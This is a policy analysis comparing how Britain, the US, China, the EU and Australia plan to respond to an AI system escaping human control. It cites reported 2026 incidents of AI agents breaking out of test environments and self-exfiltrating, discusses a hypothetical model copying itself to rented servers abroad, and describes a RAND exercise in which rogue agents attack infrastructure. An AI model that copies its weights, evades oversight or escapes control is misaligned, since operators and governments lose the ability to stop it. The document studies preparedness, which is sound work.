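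Mohamed's question was one of several that members submitted on 20 February. Another was about what mechanisms coordinated preparedness for loss of control across government. Kanishka Narayan answered for the technology department on 5 March. He said many experts took the possibility seriously, and he described two lines of research. The AI Security Institute was studying the capabilities that could help AI evade human control and how prone models are to misaligned actions. The Alignment Project, a funding consortium, was distributing up to £27 million for work on systems that behave as intended. He named no committee, lead department, plan or exercise (Parallel Parliament). In another answer that day, about risks from advanced AI in general, he said the government was preparing for the possibility of "very rapid progress with transformative impacts", and again cited strategy and research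 (Parallel Parliament).

Ministers often say little about security, so a short written answer is weak evidence that no arrangements exist. Even so, the department's Central AI Risk Function was an obvious body for Narayan to name. The department had told Parliament in 2024 that this function was responsible for how the government identifies, assesses and prepares for AI risks, working with the departments that own those risks.

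The position began to change after the summer's incidents. In September, Narayan announced £115 million for two programmes, one of which is to build the government's ability to respond to incidents with AI agents (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). By October, officials were working out how to respond to such incidents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

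Singapore's government also treated the escapes as a matter of cyber security. A member of its parliament, Lee Hui Ying, asked how the whole government was assessing the risk after reports that OpenAI models had carried out cyber attacks autonomously. In a written answer of 5 August, the digital ministry, MDDI (2026), referred her to a minister's reply of 5 May about AI and cyber security, which predated the summer's escapes. The exchange shows only how one ministry handled the news, because the question was about cyber risk and a parliamentary answer is much less detailed than a risk register.

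### Whether the chronic label leaves a gap

The British government's explanation for treating chronic risks separately covers such risks in general, not AI specifically, but it is persuasive for many of AI's effects. Job losses and a gradual decline in public trust have no starting date, and an emergency committee could do little about them. A five-year probability would not mean much, since some of these changes are already under way.

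Emergency planning can still cover AI when it is classified as a chronic risk. Whenever the government updates the national assessment and the register, the owner of each acute risk must provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, interact with that risk and make it worse. The officials who plan for cyber attacks therefore have to consider attackers who use AI. The government's national stockpiles and expert response teams could also be useful whatever caused the disruption.

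Classifying AI as a chronic risk leaves a gap in response planning. The government's commitment to plan, with a lead department for each risk, applies to the National Security Risk Assessment. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* contains no equivalent commitment. It lists examples of mitigations, with a warning that they may not represent current policy. If AI appears in the system only as a chronic risk, no department has a published duty to plan the immediate response to a model's escape. The department responsible for the cyber risk comes closest, but it would be planning for an attacker rather than an escaped model.

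The government can list a problem as both a chronic and an acute risk, so AI's chronic label does not by itself explain why loss of control has no acute entry. Climate change and antimicrobial resistance are chronic risks, for example, but floods, heatwaves and outbreaks of infectious disease have acute entries. AI misuse is already covered by the acute entries on cyber attacks, but none of the acute risks the government has described publicly covers loss of control. Ministers could add an entry for it without changing AI's chronic status, which is roughly what Mohamed had asked about.

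Such an entry would fit the government's definition of an acute risk fairly well. The guide defines acute risks as discrete, time-bound events that require a sudden emergency response. A model copying itself abroad over a weekend would be sudden, but it would be time-bound only if someone could recover the copies. Passive loss of control, the slow handover of decisions to AI systems, belongs with the chronic risks.

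The classified assessment may already contain an entry. The guide says that the public register omits some highly sensitive areas, although that passage is about conflict between states. Jarvis's answer gives little support to this possibility. When asked directly about the public register, he pointed to the technology department's document and did not mention the national assessment.

A more practical objection is that officials have no sound basis for scoring the likelihood of a catastrophic loss of control, because it has never happened. Past pandemics, by contrast, help them estimate the likelihood of one caused by even an unknown pathogen. But the register does not require precedents. It includes a nuclear miscalculation between states other than the UK and its allies, and officials scored that too. A rough likelihood band would be easy to criticise, but it would give the outside experts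 something to challenge.

A register entry would not guarantee a good plan, as the Covid-19 pandemic showed. Officials had modelled their worst-case pandemic on influenza, but Covid-19 was caused by a coronavirus. They have since widened their approach to include all five routes by which a disease can spread. A loss-of-control scenario could fail in the same way if it covered only one route, such as a model escaping from a company's test environment, and the actual incident involved a system that was running a hospital's computers with full permission.

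## Official documents outside the United States that name loss of control

Several governments outside the United States have written AI loss of control, or AI incidents in general, into official documents. Some only name a concern, while others require developers to assess the risk or report incidents. A response plan gives a particular body the job and the means of stopping the system. As of early December 2026, none of the main documents from China, the European Union, Britain and Australia does this for a model that has copied itself out of its developer's reach. The EU has gone furthest in law, with binding duties to assess and report, and Britain has begun funding a response capability.

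### China's national emergency plan

China issued a new National Emergency Response Plan in February 2025. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the plan lists "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security as an area that needs "mass monitoring and prevention". *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, an Open Forum article by Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors, makes the stronger claim that China is the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis.

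The plan lists AI incidents for officials to watch for, but the listing does not by itself settle who would respond to one. The plan recognises four kinds of emergency, which are natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies, and "social security" incidents such as terrorism and financial crises. The summary by Chinascope, a site that translates Chinese official sources, does not mention AI under any of them. If an escaped model shut down a port, officials would presumably treat the event as an accident.

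The listing still matters because China has an established emergency system that AI can be added to. The Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, responding, and rebuilding. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should "establish systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI.

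### The safety framework and the guide for AI services

China's AI Safety Governance Framework is the document that names loss of control most directly. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the non-binding framework in 2024 with CNCERT, the national computer emergency team. Their September 2025 update made "prevent loss of control" a governance principle and called for more agreement on tackling the risk together.

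According to a Carnegie Endowment analysis that Zhang and colleagues cite, the framework also warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. This is mainly a worry about people misusing what a model has learned, so "loss of control" in a Chinese document does not always refer to a system that escapes its operators.

TC260's emergency response guide for generative AI services is more practical. The committee adopted it on 15 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories taken from an existing national standard. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) lists content security breaches, data leaks and cyber attacks among them, and Zhang and colleagues also list model tampering and hidden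 backdoors. The guide recommends automatic, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, and it applies the emergency law's four phases to the companies that provide the services.

Incidents have four levels of severity, which the 2024 draft called general, moderate, severe and particularly severe. The level depends partly on how important the affected service and data are, and on how serious the business losses are. Under the draft, a response team would assess the incident, activate the relevant emergency plan and act immediately to reduce the harm.

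This procedure would work well for a chatbot that leaks its users' conversations, since the provider can take the service offline. It fits the rented-computer case poorly because an unreleased model has no public users, and its copies would have caused few or no business losses during the first weekend. The provider might therefore give the escape a low rating or never apply the guide. Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's AI safety rules mainly target harms from content and security failures, rather than catastrophic risks.

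In early 2026 the Chinese authorities acted quickly against OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that had spread through technology companies and local governments. CNCERT warned that it might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. Central regulators restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security. A state-backed industry alliance told organisations to monitor agents and shut down abnormal behaviour. These measures depended on organisations being able to switch off their own copies.

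### A proposal to add capability thresholds

In November 2025, Zhang and colleagues proposed adding frontier safety policies to this system, and they have since updated the proposal. In a frontier safety policy, a developer commits to test its models for dangerous capabilities and to apply particular safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. For instance, a company might promise to tighten security around its weights and notify regulators if a model copies itself during a test. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and 12 companies had one by December 2025.

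The paper recommends that Chinese regulators make these policies compulsory for frontier developers and require evaluations of catastrophic risk. It places the policies in the first two phases of the emergency law. Choosing the thresholds and safeguards would be part of prevention and preparedness, and regular testing would provide early warning. The paper compares this approach to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes, which reduce losses once a fire has started.

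The paper's suggestions for the response phase are therefore brief. Developers could restrict access to a dangerous model, and firms that rent out computing power could cut off its access to the hardware it needs to spread. The same firms, with help from the authorities, could look for signs of "rogue AI replication" beforehand. The paper describes these measures as possible implementations and does not specify which ministry would give the orders or what would happen if the servers were abroad.

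The case for compulsion rests largely on the poor record of voluntary promises:

- Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, promised in December 2024 to assess their models' safety before release. A survey by the social enterprise Concordia AI found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations.
- Three Chinese companies promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, and none of them has done so. Several Western signatories have also failed to publish one.
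- In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems.

Chinese regulators could build on a voluntary framework that Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2025. It sets thresholds for loss of control, among other risks. Its "yellow lines" are early warnings, and crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on a model's further development or release.

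Compulsory policies would give officials earlier notice of which models might escape, but they would help less during an actual escape, especially if the tests had missed the ability that made it possible.

### What European Union law requires

The EU's AI Act calls the most capable general-purpose models "models with systemic risk". Article 55 requires their developers to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

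The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. It names loss of control as one of four systemic risks that need special attention, along with weapons of mass destruction, sophisticated cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. A company that signs the Code must write a safety and security framework before it puts a model on the market. The framework divides risk into tiers based on measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that no current model has reached. The company also estimates when it might develop a model beyond the highest tier, which would give the authorities time to plan a response.

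Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but those that do not must show in some other way that they comply with Article 55. In practice, the EU therefore expects the leading developers to assess loss of control, whereas China's framework only recommends preventing it.

The Code also gives signatories two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Such breaches include self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems. In the rented-computer case, a signatory would have to report the escape even if nobody had been hurt, which California's law generally would not require. The EU's rules may not apply to a model still being tested, however, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

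Once the AI Office has a report, the Commission can demand that a developer reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Of the four governments, the EU therefore has the strongest rules for the period before an escape and the first days after it. But a recall works only on copies that the developer controls. The Act does not give the Commission a team to find the others, and if they were running outside the EU, the Commission would need another government's help.

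Article 73 of the Act contains a separate duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. The Act classes a system as high-risk based on its use, such as hiring or running critical infrastructure, rather than on how capable the underlying model is. Most of the high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in many cases until December 2027. Article 55 is therefore the safer guide to developers' current obligations. Article 73 would be useful if the AI system running a power station began to resist its operators, but it would add little for an unreleased model.

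### British statements since September 2026

When asked in March 2026 about preparing for loss of control, British ministers described research. By the autumn, after AI agents had broken out of test environments, ministers were also discussing how to respond to a loss of control.

In a written statement to Parliament on 7 September, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, warned that AI capabilities might advance faster than the techniques to secure and control them, creating a significant risk to public safety and national security. He also argued that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the summer's incidents. Most of the measures he listed, such as better security guidance and a bill to strengthen the cyber defences of essential services, follow from that view.

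The main exception is the programme for responding to incidents with AI agents. It shares £115 million from the Defence Investment Plan with a biosecurity programme. The statement does not explain how the money is divided, which department would lead a response or when a plan might be ready. In a letter to a parliamentary committee on 23 September, Narayan said only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

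On 12 October the Cabinet Office announced that the government would explore strengthening the cyber bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from emerging AI risks, including "AI loss of control risk, where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". Narayan had not given Parliament this explanation of the term in March. The Cabinet Office also acknowledged that a major incident with AI agents could unfold faster and more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. The AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were studying how to respond, and officials would look at ways to report near misses.

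Two days later, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) announced that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee would assess the bill's proposed protections, including companies' procedures for reporting incidents.

The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, discussed the subject on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other Commons committees. He quoted a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, although the institute was "highly uncertain". The institute also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

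Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and four principles for an international agreement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the principles: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage risks, and AI should be kept away from bad actors. He hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. An agreement could help if a model escaped across borders, but the principles do not yet specify who would step in or how.

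The same hearing included an example of planning that had worked. In the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), Burnham says that the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and had just been hit by an AI-enabled cyber attack, followed "a well-rehearsed plan" and took services offline as a precaution. Regular payments continued, and there was no evidence at that point that anyone had taken personal data. The department could protect itself by disconnecting its own systems, but that would not be enough against an escaped model.

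Neither Narayan's September statement nor Downing Street's announcement of 30 November commits the government to a response plan for loss of control. The gap has still narrowed since March, because the government now has money for an incident response capability, officials working on the problem and a cabinet committee that could decide who is in charge. It has not published which department would lead, what would trigger a response or which legal powers responders would use. A National Cyber Action Plan is due on 9 December, but Downing Street says it is meant to protect businesses and the public through better cyber defences.

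### Australia's crisis framework

Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 would handle AI incidents through existing crisis arrangements. According to Open Forum, the government says it is preparing for "any potential AI-related incident" and assessing how AI harms fit into the Australian Government Crisis Management Framework. That framework names a lead minister, a coordinating department and a national plan for each type of hazard. AI incidents do not yet have their own entry, from which an official facing an escaped model would know whom to call.

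Grundy and Sadler fear that officials would treat an AI crisis as a cyber incident by default. The cyber security minister would then lead, and the Department of Home Affairs would coordinate. The framework defines cyber incidents as events that affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. They argue that a model that copies itself and evades its operators does not fit this definition, because the harm comes from its behaviour rather than from a compromised system. This is only partly right, because a model that escapes by hacking does compromise a system. Their objection is stronger for a model that rents a server, a case the US cyber plan might also miss.

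They propose making AI incidents an explicit category in the framework, with its own crisis plan. The plan would bring AI companies, data centre operators and safety experts into the government's National Coordination Mechanism before an emergency, and settle who can authorise measures such as pausing a service. They also want the government to check that its critical infrastructure law covers the companies that supply computing power for advanced AI. They urge Australia to follow China's lead, but such a plan would be more specific about loss of control than the Chinese documents are.

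The table shows how far each document goes:

| Document | Legal status | How far it goes on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| China: National Emergency Response Plan, February 2025 | Government plan | Calls for monitoring of AI security in general; assigns no specific response to loss of control |
| China: AI Safety Governance Framework, updated September 2025 | Non-binding | Names it and makes prevention a principle |
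| China: guide for generative AI services, September 2025 | Guidance for providers | Assigns providers a response to service security incidents; an escaped model fits poorly |
| China: frontier safety policies, November 2025 | Researchers' proposal | Would require assessment |
| EU: AI Act, Article 55 | Binding since August 2025 | Requires assessment of systemic risks and reports of serious incidents |
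| EU: Code of Practice, July 2025 | Voluntary way to comply with Article 55 | Names it, requires signatories to assess it and sets reporting deadlines |
| EU: AI Act, Article 73 | Commission proposed postponing high-risk rules | Requires reports of serious incidents in high-risk uses |
| UK: Narayan's statement, September 2026 | Policy statement | Names the concern and funds a response capability |
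| UK: Cabinet Office announcement, October 2026 | Policy announcement | Names it; response arrangements under development |
| UK: Burnham's announcement, November 2026 | Policy announcement | Names the concern and proposes international principles |
| Australia: National AI Plan, December 2025 | Policy plan | Covers AI incidents in general; their place in the crisis framework is under review |

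## Why the plans are missing: oversight, method or considered choice

Britain, the United States, China, the European Union and Australia organise emergency planning in very different ways. Yet as of early December 2026 none of them had published a plan for stopping an AI system that has escaped control. There are at least five possible explanations, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Explanation | What the record should show if it is true | Remedy |
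|---|---|---|
| Failure of imagination | No official mention of the scenario before it happened | Make officials invent and test scenarios as a routine task |
| Organisational neglect | Warnings in several departments, with none in charge of the response | Name a lead agency in advance |
| Method | Loss of control missing from ranked lists of risks but present in documents that need no likelihood score | Plan from scenarios instead of probabilities |
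| Considered choice | A decision with reasons, and a statement of what evidence would change it | Publish the reasons and review them |
| Secrecy | Officials who behave as if they have a plan but will not describe it | Publish an outline and brief the people who must act |

The British record is the most detailed, and it largely rules out ignorance as the reason the plans are missing. More likely, many officials knew about the risk but no department had to prepare for it, although ministers also chose to put research first.

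### Failure of imagination

The phrase is associated with the official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001, when al-Qaeda hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), a chapter of the inquiry's final report, blamed failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. It did not mean that nobody had thought of using planes as weapons. Several people had:

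- In 1995 a man involved in a plot against airliners told the Philippine authorities that he and an accomplice had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters.
- In August 1998 US intelligence agencies heard that a group of Libyans hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center. They could not corroborate the report.
- Also in 1998, the White House counter-terrorism coordinator, Richard Clarke, ran an exercise in which terrorists filled a Learjet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but would need rules of engagement from the President, and no mechanism existed for getting them. The exercise ended without a clear answer.
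- In August 1999 the aviation regulator's intelligence office listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among its scenarios. It judged this unlikely because dead hijackers could not bargain for the release of prisoners.

Military planners also proposed an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon. They dropped it as too unrealistic and as a distraction from their main subject, a war in Korea.

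The Commission found that the work that should have followed was lacking. Since Pearl Harbor, intelligence analysts had developed a method for avoiding surprise attacks. They would think about how an attack might be launched, identify signs of it, collect intelligence on those signs, and adopt defences against the most dangerous possibilities. Nobody applied this method to hijacked aircraft. If they had, they might have counted flight training by suspected terrorists as a sign. In August 2001 CIA leaders received a briefing about an arrest under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but it had no effect on the warning system. The Commission therefore called for "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination", so that it would not depend on one perceptive official.

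Official documents mentioned AI loss of control before the escapes of summer 2026, which suggests that governments had not simply failed to imagine it. In November 2023 Britain and other countries signed the Bletchley declaration, which warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", according to the House of Lords Library. Britain's AI Security Institute has described "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" as a worst case, in a passage quoted by a peer in a Lords exchange that Westminster Brief reproduced. By February 2026 the technology department had scenarios in its own risk register.

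The Commission's fuller meaning fits the AI record better. British officials have thought about how control might fail, and the AI Security Institute studies capabilities that could serve as warning signs. Reporting laws in California and the EU would collect some of the evidence. The last step, defence, is the weak one. Most published defences are measures for developers to carry out, and Britain did not announce money for a government response until September 2026.

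A serious objection to this reading of the record is that it relies on hindsight. The Commission itself quoted the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote of Pearl Harbor that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event but full of conflicting meanings before it. Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculative theory among tens, and probably hundreds, of thousands of warnings. He also admitted that his own policy advice would not have prevented the attacks even if the government had acted on it immediately. Falkenrath complained in his review essay, *The 9/11 Commission Report*, that the Commission's discussion of the four failures did not explain how different policies could have stopped the attacks. Richard Posner, in a book on intelligence reform summarised by the Hoover Institution, accused the Commission of neglecting the scholarship on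 surprise attacks. A RAND commentary of October 2026 still called the lessons of 9/11 contested.

Applied to AI, the objection is that a list of early warnings cannot show that officials were wrong not to act, because governments receive warnings about many dangers that never materialise, and people mostly remember the warnings that came true. The list does show that officials had heard of the problem.

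### A risk that is nobody's job

An organisation can know about a danger and still do little. In *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* (2006), Max Bazerman describes a predictable surprise as an event that catches an organisation off guard even though its leaders had all the information they needed to anticipate it. He developed the idea with Michael Watkins, and they applied it to 9/11 and the collapse of the energy company Enron.

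Part of their explanation is psychological. People discount the future, prefer harm from inaction to harm from action, and pay little attention to dangers they have not experienced. The other causes are organisational and political. Information sits in separate departments, no one is specifically responsible for preventing the disaster, and staff find it safest to do only their own jobs. Leaders also get little credit for averting a disaster the public never knew about. Bazerman estimates that sealing every airliner's cockpit door before 2001 would have cost about $1 billion and would have prevented the September 11 attacks. An official who had made the airlines pay for this would have had to justify the expense without an attack to show why it was needed.

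Loss of control fits only part of Bazerman's definition of a predictable surprise. He says that the details of such an event are uncertain but that there is little doubt a large disaster is coming. Experts do not agree that a catastrophic loss of control is coming. The definition better fits smaller events, such as agents breaking out of a test environment, which researchers had warned about before it happened.

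The organisational part is easier to check. Neglect of this kind should leave warnings in several places and no named owner of the response, and the British record shows both. When Iqbal Mohamed asked who coordinated preparedness, Kanishka Narayan replied by describing research. Parallel Parliament's *Iqbal Mohamed*, the website's page on the MP, shows that four of his other questions received the same reply, word for word. One asked for a definition of loss of control. The others asked:

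- what the technology department was doing about the risk in the short, medium and long term
- whether it had run scenario exercises
- whether it would consider legal powers to direct developers during an incident.

The reply did not say whether any exercise had taken place.

In 2024, a minister said that one task of the Central AI Risk Function was to identify "relevant risk owners" across government (Parallel Parliament). But the government has not publicly named an owner for its loss-of-control scenarios.

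Suppose the copied model is now running on rented computers abroad and the developer has alerted the British government. The AI Security Institute understands how such models behave, but its published role is research. The National Cyber Security Centre handles attacks on networks, but this model has paid for its servers rather than broken into them. The Foreign Office would have to approach the other country's government. The Cabinet Office coordinates emergencies that affect many departments, but may not yet consider this an emergency. Each could reasonably help while expecting another to lead. American officials would face a similar choice among CISA, the FBI, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the White House task force.

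When the 9/11 Commission asked who had been managing the case of two future hijackers whom the CIA lost track of in Bangkok, one answer was that "everyone had the job". In December 1998 the director of central intelligence, George Tenet, had written in a memo that "we are at war" with al-Qaeda and that he wanted no resources spared. The head of the National Security Agency thought the memo applied only to the CIA, while CIA officials thought it was meant for the other agencies.

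The obvious remedy is to choose a lead agency in advance. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for each class of AI crisis and describes it as one of the cheaper steps available before an emergency. It also cites research by the think tank Chatham House, which found that governments built their response networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and Covid-19 rather than beforehand. But Tenet's memo suggests that a title alone would not be enough. He was formally in charge of the intelligence community but did not control most of its budgets, and his order had little effect. A lead agency for AI would need authority over other departments' contributions, or at least their prior agreement.

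Britain has begun to move in this direction. By September 2026 the AI minister's post spanned the Cabinet Office and the business and science department, and in November the Prime Minister announced a cabinet committee on AI. The MP Darren Jones had already called for an AI sub-committee of the National Security Council in August 2023, according to Tech Monitor. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, a select committee chair wrote to the minister about reporting rules, testing and voluntary commitments. The published letter, House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), contains no question about who would lead a response.

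### A method that filters out the risk

Loss of control could also be missing because of how governments compile their lists. Britain's national assessment requires a likelihood estimate, covers a short horizon and, according to Mengesha and colleagues, sets a minimum likelihood of one in 100,000 years. They argue that these rules exclude, by definition, the kind of novel and uncertain event that advanced AI might cause.

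If this explanation is right, loss of control should be absent from lists that score likelihood and present in documents that don't. The technology department's AI register includes it while the public national register has no entry for it, which supports the explanation, though outsiders don't know whether the department's register also scores likelihood.

Other comparisons weaken the case that method explains the gap. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* doesn't score probability, but its AI chapter still has no loss-of-control scenario. The national register scores some events without precedent, such as a nuclear miscalculation between other states. The register's minimum likelihood is very low, and Mengesha and colleagues note that some forecasts for advanced AI are now well above it. The US National Response Framework doesn't rank hazards, yet it has the same gap.

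The risk assessment method is therefore unlikely to be the main cause in every country. In Britain, however, it makes neglect easier, because officials do not have to ask ministers whether they want a plan for a risk outside the national assessment. Bazerman warns against looking for a single cause of such failures, partly because fixing one cause leaves the others in place.

Mengesha and colleagues would start from a scenario instead. One of their examples is almost identical to the rented-computer case. Officials can ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible and what legal powers could be used to stop it, without estimating its probability. Britain's National Capabilities Assessment, which tests the government's ability to respond to emergencies, could take on this work. Mengesha and colleagues found no body named as responsible for the AI part, so changing the method would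 still depend on giving someone the job.

### A decision to gather evidence first

Officials may have understood the risk and reasonably decided that other work came first. British ministers' statements give this some support. In December 2025 the AI minister told Parliament that the AI Security Institute's role was "to build an evidence base" on these risks (Parallel Parliament). The same day Baroness Lloyd, responding for the government to a question about superintelligent AI, cited "considerable debate and uncertainty" (Parallel Parliament). The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had told a committee that she was considering action in specific areas instead of one large AI bill, according to the House of Lords Library.

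These statements explain a preference for research and a reluctance to legislate, but not why a department could not write down whom to call in an emergency, since that needs no new law. A considered decision against a plan should also have left a record of the alternatives and of what evidence would change the decision, but ministers have published neither.

The British government announced funding for incident response within about two months of the July break-in. Acting only after the break-in is consistent with a policy of waiting for evidence, but also with Bazerman's account, in which people respond to dangers they have seen. The United States, for example, created its Office of Homeland Security only after 9/11. Outsiders could tell the two explanations apart if ministers had said in advance which events would lead them to start planning.

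Counter-terrorism before 2001 offers a parallel. A senior CIA analyst argued that it would be a mistake to reorganise the work around "catastrophic" terrorism, since most attacks and most of their costs were smaller. This was a considered judgement that fitted the evidence of the time. A week before the September 11 attacks, Richard Clarke wrote that some officials implicitly regarded al-Qaeda as a nuisance that killed about 20 Americans every 18 to 24 months. On that view, existing policy might be proportionate. According to the 9/11 Commission, nobody brought the disagreement into the open by calling for a formal national assessment. The equivalent for AI would be a published judgement on whether loss of control deserves a plan, which critics could then challenge.

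### Plans that nobody has published

All of these explanations apply only if there is no plan, which public documents cannot prove. Britain's national assessment is classified, and the White House has reportedly been developing secret safety measures with AI companies. The companies have also made unpublished preparations for worst-case scenarios, as Curi (2026) revealed in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, though a company's plan for its own crisis does not cover what a government should do.

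The identical replies to Mohamed could have been meant to protect a secret plan or to avoid admitting that none existed. Officials' later actions are more informative. In October 2026, British agencies were still studying how to respond to incidents with AI agents, and the American task force was only starting its 120 days of work. Governments with finished plans would have less need for this work, so it is unlikely that either had a complete plan agreed across government by then. A military or intelligence agency could still have a narrower one.

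A secret plan would also have limited use. The 9/11 Commission found that, before the attacks, many generals and admirals lacked the clearance to read military planning documents on al-Qaeda. In the last weeks of 1999, by contrast, warnings reached local police and airport managers, and the government as a whole seemed to act together. The Commission gave much of the credit to shared information. Stopping a copied model would depend on a cloud company's staff and on police in another country, few of whom would have clearance to read a British or American plan. A government could keep its technical methods secret and still publish the name of the lead department and a phone number for the cloud company to call.

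## The case for writing a plan before the event

In October 2025, RAND researchers Boudreaux, Vermeer, Horton and Kalra published *The Case for AI Loss of Control Response Planning*, which includes a first outline. They argue that planning a response is urgent, even though nobody knows whether loss of control will happen. Gruetzemacher found that the literature had dealt almost exclusively with preventing loss of control rather than responding to it.

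The planners do not object to prevention, but they doubt that governments will do enough of it in time. Smith, Boudreaux, Vermeer and their colleagues expect US policy on the most advanced AI to develop mainly through crises. They argue that the technology's effects could be very large but are too uncertain for policymakers to deal with mostly in advance. A panel of 24 US experts was also pessimistic about legislation. The panel assessed 11 kinds of measures for RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* over three rounds in January and February 2025, and grew more sceptical as the rounds went on. The researchers concluded that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term. The panel met more than a year before the escapes of summer 2026, so its members might answer differently now.

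### The argument in five premises

The case for planning, which several RAND researchers have helped to develop, comes down to five premises:

1. An AI system could plausibly escape human control in the next few years.
2. The damage could be severe.
3. Existing emergency plans do not fit such an event.
4. Planning is cheap.
5. Planning exposes gaps in authority that officials could not close during a crisis.

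The first premise is easier to defend than it was in 2025. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) cites the loss-of-control incidents of the previous six months as evidence that once-hypothetical risks are now concrete. Some officials are worried too. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a survey about humans losing control of AI, in which nearly half of the respondents were current or former Defense Department employees.

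Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects AI accidents for a more general reason. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that failures in complex, tightly connected systems interact in ways nobody can foresee, so some accidents will happen no matter what safety devices are installed. Companies are now adding unpredictable AI agents to such systems. This is a good reason to expect frequent AI accidents, but a weaker reason to expect one that people cannot bring under control.

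The second premise does not depend on human extinction. Vermeer doubts that AI could easily cause it, and wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war were more tangible concerns. A response plan would be of little use if people had permanently lost control. Gruetzemacher recommends preparing for those scenarios by investing in resilience beforehand, so that an AI system has less to attack. A plan is more useful for what *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., 2025) calls bounded loss of control, which people can still contain.

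The third premise remains mostly true in December 2026, although developers now have federal guidance on preparing for escapes.

The low cost of a plan matters to the argument because the emergency may never come. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, point out that national security leaders rarely choose what to worry about. The September 11 attacks, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each upset a US president's plans. Writing a plan takes officials' time, some specialist advice and regular exercises. Buying the equipment and hiring the people to carry it out could cost far more, so the fourth premise is easiest to defend when it refers only to the plan itself.

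Writing a plan can show officials which legal powers and international agreements they lack. Suppose a draft says that the government will order a cloud company to shut down a copy of an escaped model. A lawyer must then find the law that permits the order. If there isn't one, ministers can ask the legislature for it, and if the servers are abroad, diplomats can negotiate an agreement. Officials are unlikely to have time for either once a model has escaped.

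### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND's evidence for the last three premises comes partly from Robot Insurgency, its exercise with a simulated National Security Council committee. Smith and colleagues held four sessions over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Seventeen of the 50 participants were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth session was a current or former official, while the third session had only one, along with nine junior analysts.

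Each session lasted two hours and had two turns. In the first, participants heard that a cyber attack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were happening around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible.

Every group tried to work out who was responsible, because the best responses to the different suspects were incompatible. Participants would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war and moved to pre-empt China elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. They wanted a broad coalition that included China if terrorists were responsible, and they would need China's help quickly to lock down networks if it was a rogue AI agent. So they looked for measures that made sense whoever the attacker was, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres. Fear of further attacks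 made them more willing to act aggressively, even if that caused more disruption.

In the second turn, set a week later, participants learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through systems worldwide and were taking control of factories. They did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

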